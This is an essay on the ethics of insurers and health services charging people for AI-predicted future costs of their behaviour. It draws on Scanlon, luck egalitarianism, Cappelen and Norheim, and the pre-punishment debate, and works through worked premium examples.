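# Should AI systems hold people responsible for the predicted future costs of their behaviour?

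## What it means to charge someone for a predicted cost

Health insurers, public health services and governments often want to know what a person's medical care will cost them. They have long estimated this from age and medical history. Now they can also use artificial intelligence, which here means software that has learned from the records of many earlier patients or customers which facts about a person tend to go with high bills. A *predicted cost* is the software's estimate of what one person will cost an insurer, health service or government over a stated period, such as the coming year.

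Some of that cost depends on whether people smoke, how much they drink, what they eat and which sports they do. An institution that knows this may impose a *lifestyle penalty*, meaning a higher price, a lower priority or a refusal, because of what somebody does or what a model predicts they will do. Insurers can charge these people more, and a health service can make them wait longer for treatment. Governments can also take predicted costs into account. A 2025 US directive, for example, told visa officers to weigh what an applicant's medical care might cost. Whether any of this is fair depends partly on what the models can do and partly on what it means to be responsible for something.

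### How insurance spreads a cost

In an insurance pool, many people each pay a fixed sum, the premium, into a common fund that pays the bills of those who fall ill. If members' claims average 3,000 euros a year, a yearly premium of 3,000 euros covers the claims but not the insurer's expenses and profit. Before a person joins, the insurer may underwrite them, which means deciding whether to cover them, on what terms and at what price.

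Insurers have a reason to look closely at applicants. When everybody pays the same price, high-risk people tend to buy insurance and low-risk people tend to leave, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose half the members of a pool cost 1,500 euros a year and half cost 4,500. A single premium of 3,000 euros would cover everyone, but the low-cost half would pay double what they cost, and if they all left, the premium would have to rise to 4,500. *On the person in personal health responsibility* (Fystro, Hofmann and Feiring, 2022) defines a different problem, moral hazard, as the tendency for people to take higher risks because they know an insurer will pay. Charging costly applicants more helps with adverse selection whatever made them costly, but it can help with moral hazard only if the cause is something they can change.

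### From data to a price

Suppose a keen off-piste skier applies for health cover. The insurer starts by collecting his age, his medical history, his answers on a form and perhaps readings from his watch. Some insurers want much more. *Страховка со скидкой* ("Insurance at a discount"), a 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, described a future in which insurers use AI to monitor customers' homes, cars, health and private lives, and promise a cheaper policy to those who agree. In the United States, Vitality is offering employers a health platform that runs on Google's Gemini. Vitality reports that clients who engaged with its programme had 4 per cent lower claims costs (Randall, *Vitality AI targets rising employer costs with health data*, 2026).

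A model then turns the data into an estimate, say 6,000 euros for the coming year. This is an average over the ways the skier's year might go. If he has a 19 in 20 chance of an ordinary year at 2,000 euros and a 1 in 20 chance of a year with a bad fall at 82,000, the average is 6,000 (0.95 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 82,000). The estimate may be good even though his actual cost will be far from it in either case.

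The next step is to work out how much of the 6,000 euros comes from the skiing. This means estimating what the same man would cost if he didn't ski. If that is 2,000 euros, his behaviour accounts for the other 4,000. An insurer can also skip this step and price on predicted cost alone, on the principle that each premium should match the person's own expected losses. It then charges for a bad gene exactly as it charges for a bad habit.

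Finally, the insurer decides whether to cover the skier and at what price. A health service using the same kind of estimate might give him a lower priority.

Only this decision holds the skier responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes being responsible from being held responsible, which it describes, roughly, as being responded to in a way that fits the judgment that one is responsible. A cost model doesn't respond to the skier. It produces the same 6,000 whether the number goes to a pricing department, a budget office or a nurse who telephones people at risk. The insurer Sun Life, for example, uses AI to find members with cancer and other expensive conditions and connect them with a suitable clinical trial, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026). Sun Life puts the average cost of cancer at $252,000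 per patient per year, so it has a strong financial reason to find these members early, and it responds by offering them care. Another institution could use the same list to charge them more, where the law allowed.

Automation makes it harder to see who is holding the applicant responsible. Prudential Hong Kong has a new underwriting tool that gives preliminary guidance within minutes, as Beinsure reported in *Prudential Hong Kong launches AI underwriting tool with Alibaba Cloud* (2026). An insurer could go further and let software set the final price without an employee reviewing it. The insurer would still be holding the applicant responsible, because people at the company chose what the software should do with a prediction of 6,000 euros.

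Institutions also respond very differently to the same facts. Fystro and colleagues imagine two drivers. Ann swerves to avoid a rockslide. Bob, driving far above the speed limit, overtakes just before an almost blind bend. Both crash into a ravine and are badly hurt. A court fines Bob and sends him to prison, and his car insurer refuses to pay for the car. The hospital treats him just as it treats Ann, and a third party pays for both their treatments.

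### Being to blame and having to pay

Bob's crash was his own doing and shows something about him, but it does not follow that he should pay for his own surgery. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon emphasised this difference in chapter 6 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he distinguished two senses of responsibility. *Attributability* means that an act expresses a person's own choice, so others can credit or blame them for it. *Substantive responsibility* means that others may fairly leave a person to bear a cost. Scanlon still distinguishes the two, although in *Morality and Responsibility* (2025) he uses the term "moral reaction responsibility" when discussing blame.

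A choice can be attributable to a person without making her substantively responsible for its consequences. In *Responsibility amid the Social Determinants of Health*, Schwan describes Paula, a poor woman who wants both to save money and to eat healthily. The only cheap food within her reach is unhealthy, so she buys it, stays solvent and becomes overweight. The choice is attributable to Paula because it shows that she sensibly puts solvency ahead of her weight. But she could not have been both solvent and a healthy weight, and Schwan finds it implausible that someone with only unhealthy options deserves to bear the burdens of the one she picked. A surcharge on Paula's insurance premium would charge her for the lack of affordable healthy food in her neighbourhood.

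Conversely, a person may have to bear a loss he never decided to accept. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), Scanlon imagines getting a notice that his gym is closing and will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April. He means to fetch his shoes and tennis racquet but forgets. He never decided to give them up, so there is no such decision to attribute to him. The gym may still dispose of them, and he has to bear the loss, because he had the choice to collect them and the gym had told him about it.

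Scanlon, then, thinks we can justify leaving someone with a loss because they had a choice under good enough conditions, whether or not they consciously made one. His earlier lectures, *The Significance of Choice* (1988), apply this to wealth. One person works hard and gets rich. Another, worn down by a bad start in life, does not try and stays poor. Each person's conduct is their own, and Scanlon thinks the rich person may take pride in it. But the difference in income may still be unjustified, because offering the poor person that kind of choice did not do enough for them. On this account, anyone who wants to leave a person with a bill has to consider what the person knew, what else they could have done, and how much of a burden it would have been on others to give them something better.

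Scanlon rejects a simpler view, which he calls the Forfeiture view. It holds that anyone who knowingly passed up a chance to avoid an outcome cannot complain about it. He compares it with his own view using the example of a town that has to dig up hazardous waste. The officials fence off the site and warn everyone to stay indoors. One woman becomes curious because of the warning, goes to look and ruins her lungs. She has no complaint on either view, but on the Forfeiture view this is because she gave it up when she went, while on Scanlon's it is because the town had already done enough to protect her.

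Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, doubts that Scanlon can say this, because the warning drew this woman to the site rather than lowering her chance of harm. Scanlon answers that people in general have reason to want such warnings, and that we cannot tailor everything to each person's peculiarities. Voorhoeve replies that officials routinely collect information on how a population responds to different warnings, so they could take people like her into account. Still, he does not accept the Forfeiture view, since he thinks it gives too little weight to protecting people from their own unwise choices.

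Stemplowska (2021), in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, objects that Scanlon treats a public warning like a vaccine whose failures nobody can foresee. If a vaccine works in 95 per cent of people and nobody can tell in advance who the other 5 per cent are, it lowers everybody's risk, so in a sense it protects even those who later fall ill. But if doctors can identify the 5 per cent beforehand, those people get nothing from it. Stemplowska argues that we can often foresee who won't be protected by a warning, since we all know people who will text while driving if they have a phone and a car.

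If she is right, good cost models make trouble for the institutions that use them. An insurer that can pick out the applicant who will go on smoking whatever the leaflets say has, with that same prediction, weakened its claim that the leaflets gave him a fair chance. (Whether any model is that good is another matter.)

Stemplowska also points out a limit to Scanlon's idea. Someone who has no complaint about suffering a harm may still have a claim to help with it. The woman at the waste site may have no complaint about her pain but still have a good one if nobody covers her medical costs. This limit matters for health insurance, where the dispute is entirely about medical costs.

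### Four applicants at 6,000 euros

In a hypothetical case, four people apply to an insurer whose members cost an average of 3,000 euros a year. The insurer's model predicts that each of them will cost 6,000 euros a year.

- A smoker who began at 14.
- The off-piste skier.
- A person with inherited high cholesterol.
- A night-shift worker of normal weight who, the model predicts, will become obese.

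The four applicants are identical in the accounts because each is expected to cost 3,000 euros more than the average member. If a pool of 1,000 members admitted all four at a common price, everyone's premium would rise by about 12 euros a year. If the applicants had to cover their own predicted costs, each would pay double the ordinary premium.

The smoker's habit is in an important sense the smoker's own, and Brown, Maslen and Savulescu (2019), in *Against Moral Responsibilisation of Health*, would agree even if quitting were very hard. They also hold that people may have too little control over such habits for the habits to justify withdrawing care. This smoker also started as a child. Schwan describes a smoker called Joe, who started as a teenager on building sites because the other workers smoked and he wanted to fit in. Joe enjoys smoking, thinks it worth the risk and has never tried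 to stop. The predicted cost could be 6,000 euros whether the applicant is like Joe or has tried to stop six times and failed.

The skier is a very clear case of attributability because he is an adult, knows the danger and likes it. Scanlon (2019), in *Health Care and Responsibility*, observes that being able to stay at home is not enough reason to make him pay, since people could also avoid injury by never walking near traffic. Scanlon would instead ask how strong people's reasons are for doing an activity, and so whether a society should let them pursue it without losing their claim to care. *From Sufficient Health to Sufficient Responsibility* similarly argues that people who take reasonable risks that go badly may be responsible for their needs, but that a health system should still treat them like everyone else, which requires someone to decide whether skiing off-piste is reasonable.

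There is no action to attribute to the applicant with high cholesterol. Luck egalitarians think inequalities are unjust when they come from luck and acceptable when they come from choice, so they would object to charging this applicant more.

The night-shift worker is the strangest of the four cases. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* argues that, even when already ill, a patient who is responsible for an action is not necessarily responsible for needing care, and that a health service that wants to penalise the patient must show that the behaviour caused the need. The night-shift worker has not yet become ill or gained weight, and has only taken a job that somebody has to do at night.

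What, if anything, should each of them pay on top of the 3,000 euros? Charging all four an extra 3,000 treats an inherited condition the same as a ski holiday. If nobody pays extra, the other members pay for the skier's falls, though only 3 of their 12 euros go towards his costs. Many people will find it natural to charge only the smoker and the skier, but the insurer would then have to decide how much. The skier is predicted to cost 3,000 euros more than the average member, and 4,000 more than he would if he didn't ski.

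## The argument that people should pay for their own choices

The best-known argument for charging the skier comes from egalitarians. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin published a two-part article, "What Is Equality?". According to *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), he wanted the distribution of resources to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". On this view, one person may fairly be richer than another because she saved while he spent, but not because she has more natural talent.

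Dworkin also distinguished two kinds of luck. *Option luck* is how a gamble turns out when someone took it deliberately, should have seen the risk and could have said no. *Brute luck* is how any other risk turns out. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, and a person hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Dworkin thought equality entitles the meteorite's victim to compensation, but not the investor, because she chose to risk a loss.

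G. A. Cohen described the aim as removing disadvantages that don't reflect people's own choices. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, wanted people to have equal opportunities for a good life. Roughly, their opportunities are equal if they could all expect to do equally well by behaving as prudently as anyone could reasonably ask. Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks the whole approach is mistaken, named it *luck egalitarianism*.

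Applied to the skier, the argument runs like this:

1. It is unfair for some people to end up worse off than others through brute luck.
2. It is not unfair for people to end up worse off through choices they made under fair conditions.
3. The skier chose his sport under fair conditions, and it adds 4,000 euros to his predicted cost for the year.
4. Somebody has to pay this money. If the skier doesn't, the other members of the pool will, and they did not choose it.
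5. So the skier should pay.

The argument applies only when a person's choices leave others worse off. Björk, Helgesson and Juth (2020) point out in *Better in theory than in practise?* that luck egalitarians differ from people who think the reckless deserve to suffer. If treating a reckless patient left nobody else worse off, luck egalitarians would want to treat him. They worry about careful patients who would wait longer and careful taxpayers or policyholders who would pay more.

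Davies draws out a consequence of this argument in *Responsibility and the recursion problem*. Suppose Vikram is responsible for breaking his leg. If a doctor sets it, somebody has to pay, but nobody has to live with an untreated leg. The wish to spare other people can therefore justify sending Vikram a bill, but not leaving his leg broken, except perhaps where treating him means not treating someone else. So the argument supports a surcharge better than it supports a refusal of care.

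Even so, many people who accept the second premise for wages hesitate to apply it to health. Tsiakiri (2025), in *Why a responsibility sensitive healthcare system is not disrespectful*, imagines two colleagues, Jack and John, on the same salary. Jack works overtime and earns more, which seems fair. She then supposes that both have eaten well and exercised, but John has smoked heavily for 20 years, and both arrive sick at an overwhelmed hospital. Tsiakiri defends giving John lower priority or a bigger bill, but she concedes that people's intuitions are divided about this case and not about the overtime.

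### The applicants again

Inherited high cholesterol is brute luck, and Dworkin proposed a way to decide how much of its cost other people should share. Insurance turns brute luck into option luck, because a person who could have insured against a loss and didn't has taken a gamble (Pomona College, *Dworkin on equality*). Nobody can insure against a condition they were born with, so Dworkin asked what cover people would have bought if they hadn't known whether they had it. The state would then charge everyone the premium for the average policy through the tax system and pay the benefit to those who have the condition (Pomona College).

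The skier looks like a clear case of option luck, but luck egalitarians disagree about what counts as fair conditions. Shlomi Segall, who has written one of the fullest luck egalitarian theories of health, argues that an action's bad results are brute luck if society could not reasonably have expected the person to avoid the action. Californians could move away from the earthquake zone, but Segall thinks it would be unreasonable to expect them to, so they keep their claim to help after a quake. People who camp on the slope of an active volcano may lose their claim to help.

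We can't apply Segall's test to decide whether it is reasonable to expect someone not to ski off-piste until we have settled what people may ask of one another, which is much of what the dispute is about. Björk and colleagues add that it would be paternalistic for health officials to decide, and that relying on what a society considers normal assumes that its conventions are right; skiing, for example, might be accepted simply because respectable people do it.

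They propose a more neutral definition. An action is imprudent only if it carries a high risk of using up a lot of common resources, the person could easily have avoided it, and the person knew all this well. The skier could stay on the marked runs, and he knows the danger. It is less clear whether a 1 in 20 chance of costing 82,000 euros in a year is a high risk of a large cost, because the definition sets no cut-offs. Rahim, in *Applying Luck Egalitarianism to Health Resource Allocation*, would decide against the skier if he was on holiday, because people who travel for leisure are less likely to be disadvantaged and a dangerous activity is closely connected to the injury it causes.

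The smoker is a harder case. Park and Davies (2023), in *Rationing, Responsibility, and Vaccination during COVID-19*, describe two ways to distinguish option luck from brute luck. On the first, an outcome is option luck if the person could have foreseen and declined the risk. On the second, it is option luck if they had a reasonable choice that would have avoided the outcome. A boy of 14 who knows that smoking kills can decline a cigarette, so his later illness may be option luck on the first view. But if everyone he wanted to be with smoked, it is much less obvious that he had a reasonable alternative. He is now an adult who buys cigarettes every day, so a luck egalitarian also has to say whether those later choices count separately or whether the addiction that began at 14 excuses them too.

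### How much a choice should cost

Even if the skier chose freely and under fair conditions, it doesn't follow that he should pay 4,000 euros, for much the same reason that Scanlon separates attributability from substantive responsibility. Shaw (2024), in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health*, takes a similar distinction from Nicole Vincent, who argues that getting from one kind of responsibility to the other requires a further premise. Serena Olsaretti calls this kind of premise a "principle of stakes", an account of which consequences may justifiably follow from a choice someone is responsible for.

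Three countries with identical mountains could pay for skiing injuries in different ways. The first could use general taxation, the second could add a levy to every lift pass, and the third could charge the injured skier. The same choice to ski would carry very different financial risks in each country, and we can't work out from the choice alone which country has set those risks fairly. The skier's knowledge of the rules doesn't settle this either, because we are asking what the rules should be.

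A luck egalitarian can answer that the fair stake is whatever the choice would otherwise cost other people. This answer fits the fourth premise of the argument, but it is an extra principle. It is also sometimes implausible, because a moment's carelessness can cost other people hundreds of thousands of euros while a lifetime of selfishness may cost them nothing.

Shaw considers filling the gap with desert instead. People would then pay only if they were morally responsible for a risky act, the act was morally wrong, and the burden was in proportion to the wrong. This would spare a man who merely forgot his seatbelt. It might catch a driver who crashed while trying to run somebody over. But Shaw doubts that harming one's own health is usually a wrong at all. She points out that smokers risk cancer themselves while placing only a tiny burden on any one taxpayer. In the example pool, the smoker's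 extra cost comes to about 3 euros a year for each member. (This works better for one smoker than for smokers in general. If 200 of the 1,000 members each cost 3,000 euros more than the rest, the common premium goes up by 600 euros.)

### Harshness, at once and over time

Anderson's most famous objection concerns an uninsured driver who drives recklessly, crashes and is badly hurt. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she argues that luck egalitarians would have to let him die because, on their view, justice gives no reason to save him from a risk he chose to take.

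Many luck egalitarians reply that fairness isn't all that matters. Dworkin never said that equality was the only value, as Pomona College notes, so he could save the driver out of ordinary humanity. Shaw finds this reply unsatisfying. She says that when one moral reason outweighs another, we should still feel some pull from the weaker one, but she feels none towards leaving a man to die because he didn't fasten his seatbelt. Her objection seems right about refusing to rescue him, but much less so about sending him a modest bill.

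*In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* gives a more practical reply. If society rescued careless people case by case, some would save money by going without insurance and relying on everyone else. A tax-funded health scheme avoids this because it treats everybody in need and has already collected their contributions.

Others set a floor, usually by letting responsibility affect someone's care only if it will not leave them badly off, say in severe pain. *From Sufficient Health to Sufficient Responsibility* describes Lynette, who ignored her doctor's advice to exercise and now has mild back pain. Many people would accept that she could wait behind George, whose pain comes from a slipped disc. The paper also allows responsibility to count below the floor when someone who isn't responsible would otherwise be left there.

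Andreas Albertsen and Lasse Nielsen have argued that people who complain of disproportionate burdens concede that some burden would be proportionate. Shaw replies that critics can hold a theory to its own standards without accepting them. Someone who opposes retribution altogether can still say that hanging a shoplifter would be disproportionate. A scale of burdens can also have an upper limit. A health system may decide that no imprudence merits more than, say, a small fee, just as a legal system may decide that no crime merits more than life imprisonment.

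A smoker who can't pay a 6,000-euro surcharge may lose his cover for everything, including a burst appendix, even though a surcharge looks mild next to a death at the roadside. In *Responsibility in health care*, Cappelen and Norheim (2005) discuss Haavi Morreim's warning that holding people responsible could lead insurance plans to exclude them. They think exclusion would be worse than denying treatment for one condition. An insurer that wanted to guarantee everyone a minimum level of care would have to keep covering people who could not pay the surcharge, or somebody else would have to cover them.

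Davies thinks harshness is worse than the usual examples suggest, because its effects build on one another. Poor health makes it harder to finish an education, hold a job and pay for decent housing, and these losses make it harder to live healthily. If a health system responds to one bad choice by delaying care or charging for it, the patient's health may get worse. The patient then makes the next choice with less money and energy, probably chooses worse, and is held responsible for that too. Davies calls this the *recursion problem*. It can arise even if everybody started with equal opportunities.

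Davies considers three solutions. The first is to keep people's positions in proportion to how responsibly they have acted, which would limit how far they can decline. But he answers that a person may still end up badly off through many small choices, each with a proportionate effect. The second is to set a minimum below which no one can fall, but a low minimum still allows a large decline, and a high one leaves little room for holding people responsible. The third is to hold people responsible only in ways that leave them able to choose well later, or to help them do so while still holding them responsible. He isn't convinced that any of these fully works.

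Davies exempts taxes on unhealthy products because they don't put conditions on treatment. An insurance surcharge falls between a tax and a condition on treatment. Customers pay it before getting ill, as with a tax, but they lose access to care if they can't pay. If they then go without treatment and get worse, the costs predicted for them next year may well be higher. So the recursion problem applies to surcharges too, at least where people have no other cover.

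### Whether it is disrespectful

A person who can afford the surcharge might still resent the judgment of him it seems to imply. Albertsen (2023), in *Discrimination Based on Personal Responsibility*, asks whether giving lower priority to people who are responsible for their ill health wrongfully discriminates against them. Lower priority here means longer waits or part-payment, which need not deny anyone care.

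According to one influential theory, discrimination is wrong when it harms members of a socially salient group, such as a race or sex, whose membership matters in many areas of life. Albertsen agrees that these policies harm people, but argues that people who are responsible for their ill health are not such a group, since the same person may be responsible for his bad teeth but not for his injuries in a car crash. Smokers may be such a group, but the policy he has in mind affects only those who are responsible for smoking and have become ill from it, so it doesn't treat anyone worse just for smoking.

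According to other theories, the wrong is disrespect. Albertsen thinks a health system can require people to wait or pay without the policy being based on a low opinion of them or expressing the idea that they matter less. The policy would apply to hikers and road cyclists as well as smokers, and these groups share little that anyone would look down on. He also thinks that taking people's choices into account respects their autonomy.

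Albertsen explicitly assumes that the policy covers every kind of risky behaviour, that people have had roughly equal opportunities, and that officials can easily tell who is responsible. He accepts that a badly implemented policy in an unequal society would probably be harmful and disrespectful discrimination. An insurer's smoking surcharge has the further problem that it applies to every smoker, healthy or ill, so the insurer can't defend it by saying that nobody pays merely for being a smoker. An insurer that also charged hikers and cyclists would be easier to defend.

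Tsiakiri goes further than Albertsen and argues that respect can give us reasons for such policies. She would protect everyone's basic needs and, above that level, allow longer waits for conditions that are not life-threatening, as well as higher co-payments and premiums. She relies partly on the *doctrine of double effect*, which sometimes permits a person to cause harm that they foresee but do not intend. She imagines a runaway trolley heading for a worker who has stumbled onto the track. The driver can divert it only towards another worker, who had been told that a train might come. She suggests that if a hospital treats the careful patient first, the careless patient's longer wait can be a side effect of a permissible choice.

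The doctrine requires the harm to be a side effect of doing good, not the means. A waiting list fits this condition better than an insurance premium does. A hospital that treats one patient first would be glad if the other recovered without its help. But when an insurer charges the smoker 3,000 euros so that other members can pay less, his payment is the means of lowering theirs. Tsiakiri could answer that the insurer wants his money and doesn't want him to suffer from losing it, but a mugger could often say the same. The case for premiums may have to rest instead on her argument from Kant, which concerns treating people as ends in themselves and the duties people have.

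### Doubts about responsibility itself

All of this assumes that people are sometimes responsible for what they do. Some philosophers deny this. They argue that if our genes and surroundings settle every decision, we could not have decided otherwise, and that if some decisions are random, we don't control those either. Shaw argues that the more we are going to harm someone for what he did, the more confident we need to be that he is responsible for it. Courts, for example, won't punish a defendant while there is reasonable doubt about his guilt. Shaw doesn't claim to prove that the philosophers who deny responsibility are right, but experts have disagreed about free will for a very long time, so there is at least some doubt about whether anyone is responsible.

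Levy (2018), in *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds the practical objection that holding people responsible for unhealthy behaviour reduces public support for the policies that would do most to prevent the harm.

Luck egalitarians don't have to blame the smoker. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions*, for instance, doesn't assume that risky health choices are morally wrong. But their argument still requires that the smoker chose to smoke in a sense that makes it fair for him to bear the cost. If nobody makes choices of that kind, all luck is brute luck, and everyone should share all the costs.

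De Marco, Douglas and Savulescu (2021), in *Healthcare, Responsibility and Golden Opportunities*, make a more modest proposal in reply. They would first give patients a "Golden Opportunity", meaning real help to live more healthily, and only then take responsibility into account. This avoids some of the doubts about a smoker who began at 14, because it no longer matters much why he started, but it doesn't answer someone who denies free will altogether. Shaw also objects that staff would have to judge patients' excuses for refusing help, when people who know the system can fake an excuse and the most vulnerable may struggle to explain theirs. An insurer following this approach could not set premiums on predicted cost alone. It would also have to know whether anyone had offered the smoker serious help to quit, and how he responded.

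Shaw thinks her objections may not rule out small burdens such as cigarette taxes and minimum prices for alcohol. These measures stigmatise people less than delayed surgery does, affect the companies that sell the products, and reach people while they are still deciding whether to take the risk. A surcharge that doubles a 3,000-euro premium is not a small burden, so on her principle an insurer would have to be very sure that the customer was responsible.

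### Charging the choice or the outcome

Several of these objections are strongest when the bill arrives after somebody has fallen ill. Cappelen and Norheim think that the critics have attacked the wrong target. Luck egalitarians should hold people responsible for their choices, they say, and not for the consequences of their choices. (They call their own view liberal egalitarian, but it rests on the same distinction between choice and luck.)

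If 1,000 people each smoke a packet a day, and 100 of them fall ill because of it in a year, treating them at 30,000 euros each costs 3 million euros. A health service could wait and charge only the 100 who fall ill, at 30,000 euros each, or it could charge all 1,000 smokers 3,000 euros each beforehand, which is about 8.20 euros a packet. Both methods raise the same amount from smokers and nothing from anyone else.

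All 1,000 smokers made the same choice. Those who fell ill differ from the others in their genes, surroundings and luck, and charging only them would make them pay for these differences as well as for smoking. Cappelen and Norheim therefore combine two principles: people should answer for their choices, and people who make the same choices should end up with the same outcomes. A tobacco tax set to cover the extra cost of treating smokers satisfies both. It should be the same for every smoker, whatever their genetic disposition or likely treatment costs.

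The tax avoids many of the earlier objections. The health service treats everybody, so nobody is left to die at the roadside. Doctors don't have to investigate their patients, and nobody has to prove that smoking caused a particular tumour. Cappelen and Norheim would keep the tax even if it didn't make anyone smoke less, because they see it as a fair way of sharing the cost.

They admit that their argument has gaps. People from poorer families are more likely to smoke, so it can be misleading to call smoking a free choice. And the state can tax cigarettes but not sitting on the sofa. This second gap isn't trivial. In the 2002 World Health Organization figures they cite, physical inactivity accounts for 3.3 per cent of the disease burden in developed countries and low fruit and vegetable intake for 3.9 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent for tobacco. The tax is also only part of their view.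 According to Albertsen's *Taxing unhealthy choices* (2016), they treat life-threatening diseases differently, as well as those that are expensive to treat relative to the patient's income or that damage the patient's political capabilities.

Björk and colleagues argue that charging people before the outcome also fails by luck egalitarians' own standards. They agree that charging afterwards is unfair, because it is brute luck which smokers get cancer, and billing those who do adds a second misfortune to the first. It is also hard to show that a person's own smoking caused their cancer when genes, asbestos and air pollution may have contributed.

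They object that charging people beforehand cuts the link between what people do and what they cost. Whether someone's vice can be taxed is itself a matter of luck. A health official who buys cigarettes as props for an anti-smoking campaign pays the tax but adds nothing to anyone's medical bills, and the same is true of a man who smokes one cigar a year. If the tax covers everything that smoking costs, it must include asthma care for smokers' children, so a smoker without children pays for harm that only parents cause. Luck egalitarians who supported such a tax would be making people pay for one another's choices, which is what they set out to prevent.

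These examples show that no tax can match the theory exactly, but they are less damaging when we consider how large the errors are. The cigar smoker pays only the tax on one cigar, whereas charging after the outcome takes 30,000 euros from one smoker and nothing from another who smoked just as much. A strict luck egalitarian may have to reject both methods, as Björk and colleagues conclude, but someone who thinks fairness is one value among several can accept a tax that is roughly fair.

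But if we accept rough fairness, we again have to decide how imprudent people must be before they are charged. Björk and colleagues warn that if the threshold is low, the policy will apply to people whom hardly anyone wants to charge, such as a man who had a heart attack after stress at work, a woman who waited too long to show her doctor a mole, or a grandfather who caught flu while minding the children. A high threshold will exempt many smokers and drinkers, so the policy will hardly differ from charging nobody.

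### Where a predictive surcharge belongs

An insurer that charges the smoker 3,000 euros extra because of a prediction seems to be charging before the outcome. He pays at the start of the year whether or not he falls ill, and the hospital doesn't ask him about his habits when he arrives. A prediction might even improve on a tax in some ways. It could take account of exercise, which no shop sells by the packet, and it could tell the man with one cigar a year from the man with a packet a day. (To do this the insurer would have to know a great deal about its customers' private lives, which the philosopher Jonathan Wolff and others think is itself disrespectful.)

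The likeness ends when the model makes different predictions for two people who make the same choice. With no further information, an insurer would charge each of the 1,000 smokers 3,000 euros. But suppose a model uses family history, among other things, to sort them into two groups of 500, and 75 people in the first group will fall ill but only 25 in the second. By the insurer's arithmetic, the fair price would then be 4,500 euros for the first group (0.15 × 30,000) and 1,500 for the second (0.05 × 30,000). They all smoke a packet a day, so the difference of 3,000 euros is entirely a charge for things they didn't choose.

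An insurer with a perfect model would charge 30,000 euros to each of the 100 smokers who are going to fall ill and nothing to the other 900. The smokers would get the same bills if the insurer waited to see who fell ill. So the better the model becomes at distinguishing between smokers with the same habit, the closer a surcharge beforehand comes to the kind of charge that Cappelen and Norheim reject. Nobody has a perfect model, but an insurer that prices on predicted cost has a strong incentive to make its model more accurate.

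It could avoid this by using data to work out how much smoking a packet a day adds to costs on average, and charging everyone who smokes that much the same amount. If it did the same for off-piste skiing, the skier would pay the average extra cost of people who ski as he does, which might be more or less than his own 4,000 euros.

The difference matters most for somebody who has inherited high cholesterol and also smokes a packet a day. Smoking may well add more to her predicted cost than to other people's, because her heart is already at risk. An insurer that based her price on her own predicted cost would then charge her more than other people for smoking the same amount. Under Cappelen and Norheim's rule, she would pay the same as every other packet-a-day smoker, and everyone in the insurance pool would share the cost of her cholesterol.

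## Being held to a prediction before acting

A flat charge for smoking a packet a day can apply only to people who smoke a packet a day. The night-shift worker has no habit like that. The insurer's model only predicts that she will become obese. If the insurer doubles her premium, she pays for obesity that she has not developed and may never develop.

### Four grounds for a charge

An insurer that wants to charge people for their behaviour could mean any of four things:

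- They did something in the past.
- They are running a risk now, whatever they do next.
- They have a habit now and will probably keep it up.
- They will probably do something that they haven't started doing.

The smoker began at 14, has probably harmed his arteries already, and will probably buy cigarettes tomorrow. An insurer could charge him extra for different reasons, and the reason matters if he quits. If the surcharge is for the habit, the insurer should drop it. If it is for the risk he runs now, the insurer should lower it gradually as his body recovers. If it is for his past, the insurer could go on charging it for life.

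A skier who buys insurance for the day pays for a risk he is taking now. If he buys a year's policy in July, the insurer is assuming he will keep skiing, but he might give it up before winter. An applicant with inherited high cholesterol is also at risk now, but their behaviour didn't cause it.

The night-shift worker is harder to classify. Lost sleep from working nights might make her gain weight even if she eats as she always has. In that case she is already at risk, much like the applicant with high cholesterol, except that her risk comes from her job. But the model's prediction may instead reflect that many people who work nights start living on snacks and stop exercising. Then the insurer is charging her for conduct she hasn't begun, though the predicted cost is 6,000 euros in both cases.

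The night-shift worker might be responsible because she took the job. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* describes Sam, who gets drunk at a party, loses control of his car on the way home and kills a pedestrian. He had no direct control over his driving by then, but he had controlled his drinking, so he still seems to blame for the death. The case for holding the night-shift worker responsible is much weaker, because everybody knows what drink does to driving, whereas she may not know how night work affects weight. According to the paper, the first smokers were not responsible for the risk they took, because nobody knew about it.

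The same paper sets less demanding conditions for charging people in advance than for penalising them when they need treatment, because an advance charge doesn't require proof that the behaviour caused an illness. People must still have had control over the activity and been able to know the danger, the risk must be considerable, and the activity must not clearly do more good than harm. These conditions exclude a tax on running shoes, for instance, although runners hurt themselves. But an insurer can charge people only for a risk they are already taking, and the night-shift worker, who hasn't eaten any of the snacks, isn't taking one.

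### Fining a driver the day before

Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about a case in which nobody doubts the prediction. *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?* (Tomlin, 2015) quotes the original version, which Christopher New published in 1992. Algy, a driver in Alaska, is going to break the speed limit at 10.31 tomorrow morning on a remote road with radar. Both he and Ben, a traffic policeman, know this. Algy radios Ben and offers to pay the fine before he speeds if Ben issues the ticket today. If Ben waits until afterwards, Algy will leave the country and pay nothing.

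New thought that Ben could take the money. Lake (2010) explains in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment* that New separated two principles people tend to confuse. The first is that it is wrong to punish someone for an offence he never commits, and the second, which is much less obvious, is that it is wrong to punish someone for an offence he will commit but hasn't yet. If the point of punishment is to give offenders what they deserve for their offences, New saw no reason why it had to come afterwards. Milevski (2014), in *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment*, quotes his conclusion that the only obstacle to prepunishment is our ignorance of the future, and that there is "no deeper moral objection".

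Saul Smilansky argued in 1994 that Ben would fail to respect Algy as a moral agent by punishing him in advance, because Algy could still change his mind, perhaps with his foot already on the pedal.

New answered that there is no point in giving Algy a chance that everyone knows he won't take. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) sets out his other replies. One is that Algy has announced what he intends to do, and it may be more respectful to believe him than to hope that his will is weak. New also imagined Japanese commanders decorating kamikaze pilots before take-off. Nobody would think this insulted the pilots' autonomy, so he asked why an early punishment should insult Algy's. The blog's answer is that we may reasonably demand more before we harm people than before we honour them, which seems right to me as far as it goes.

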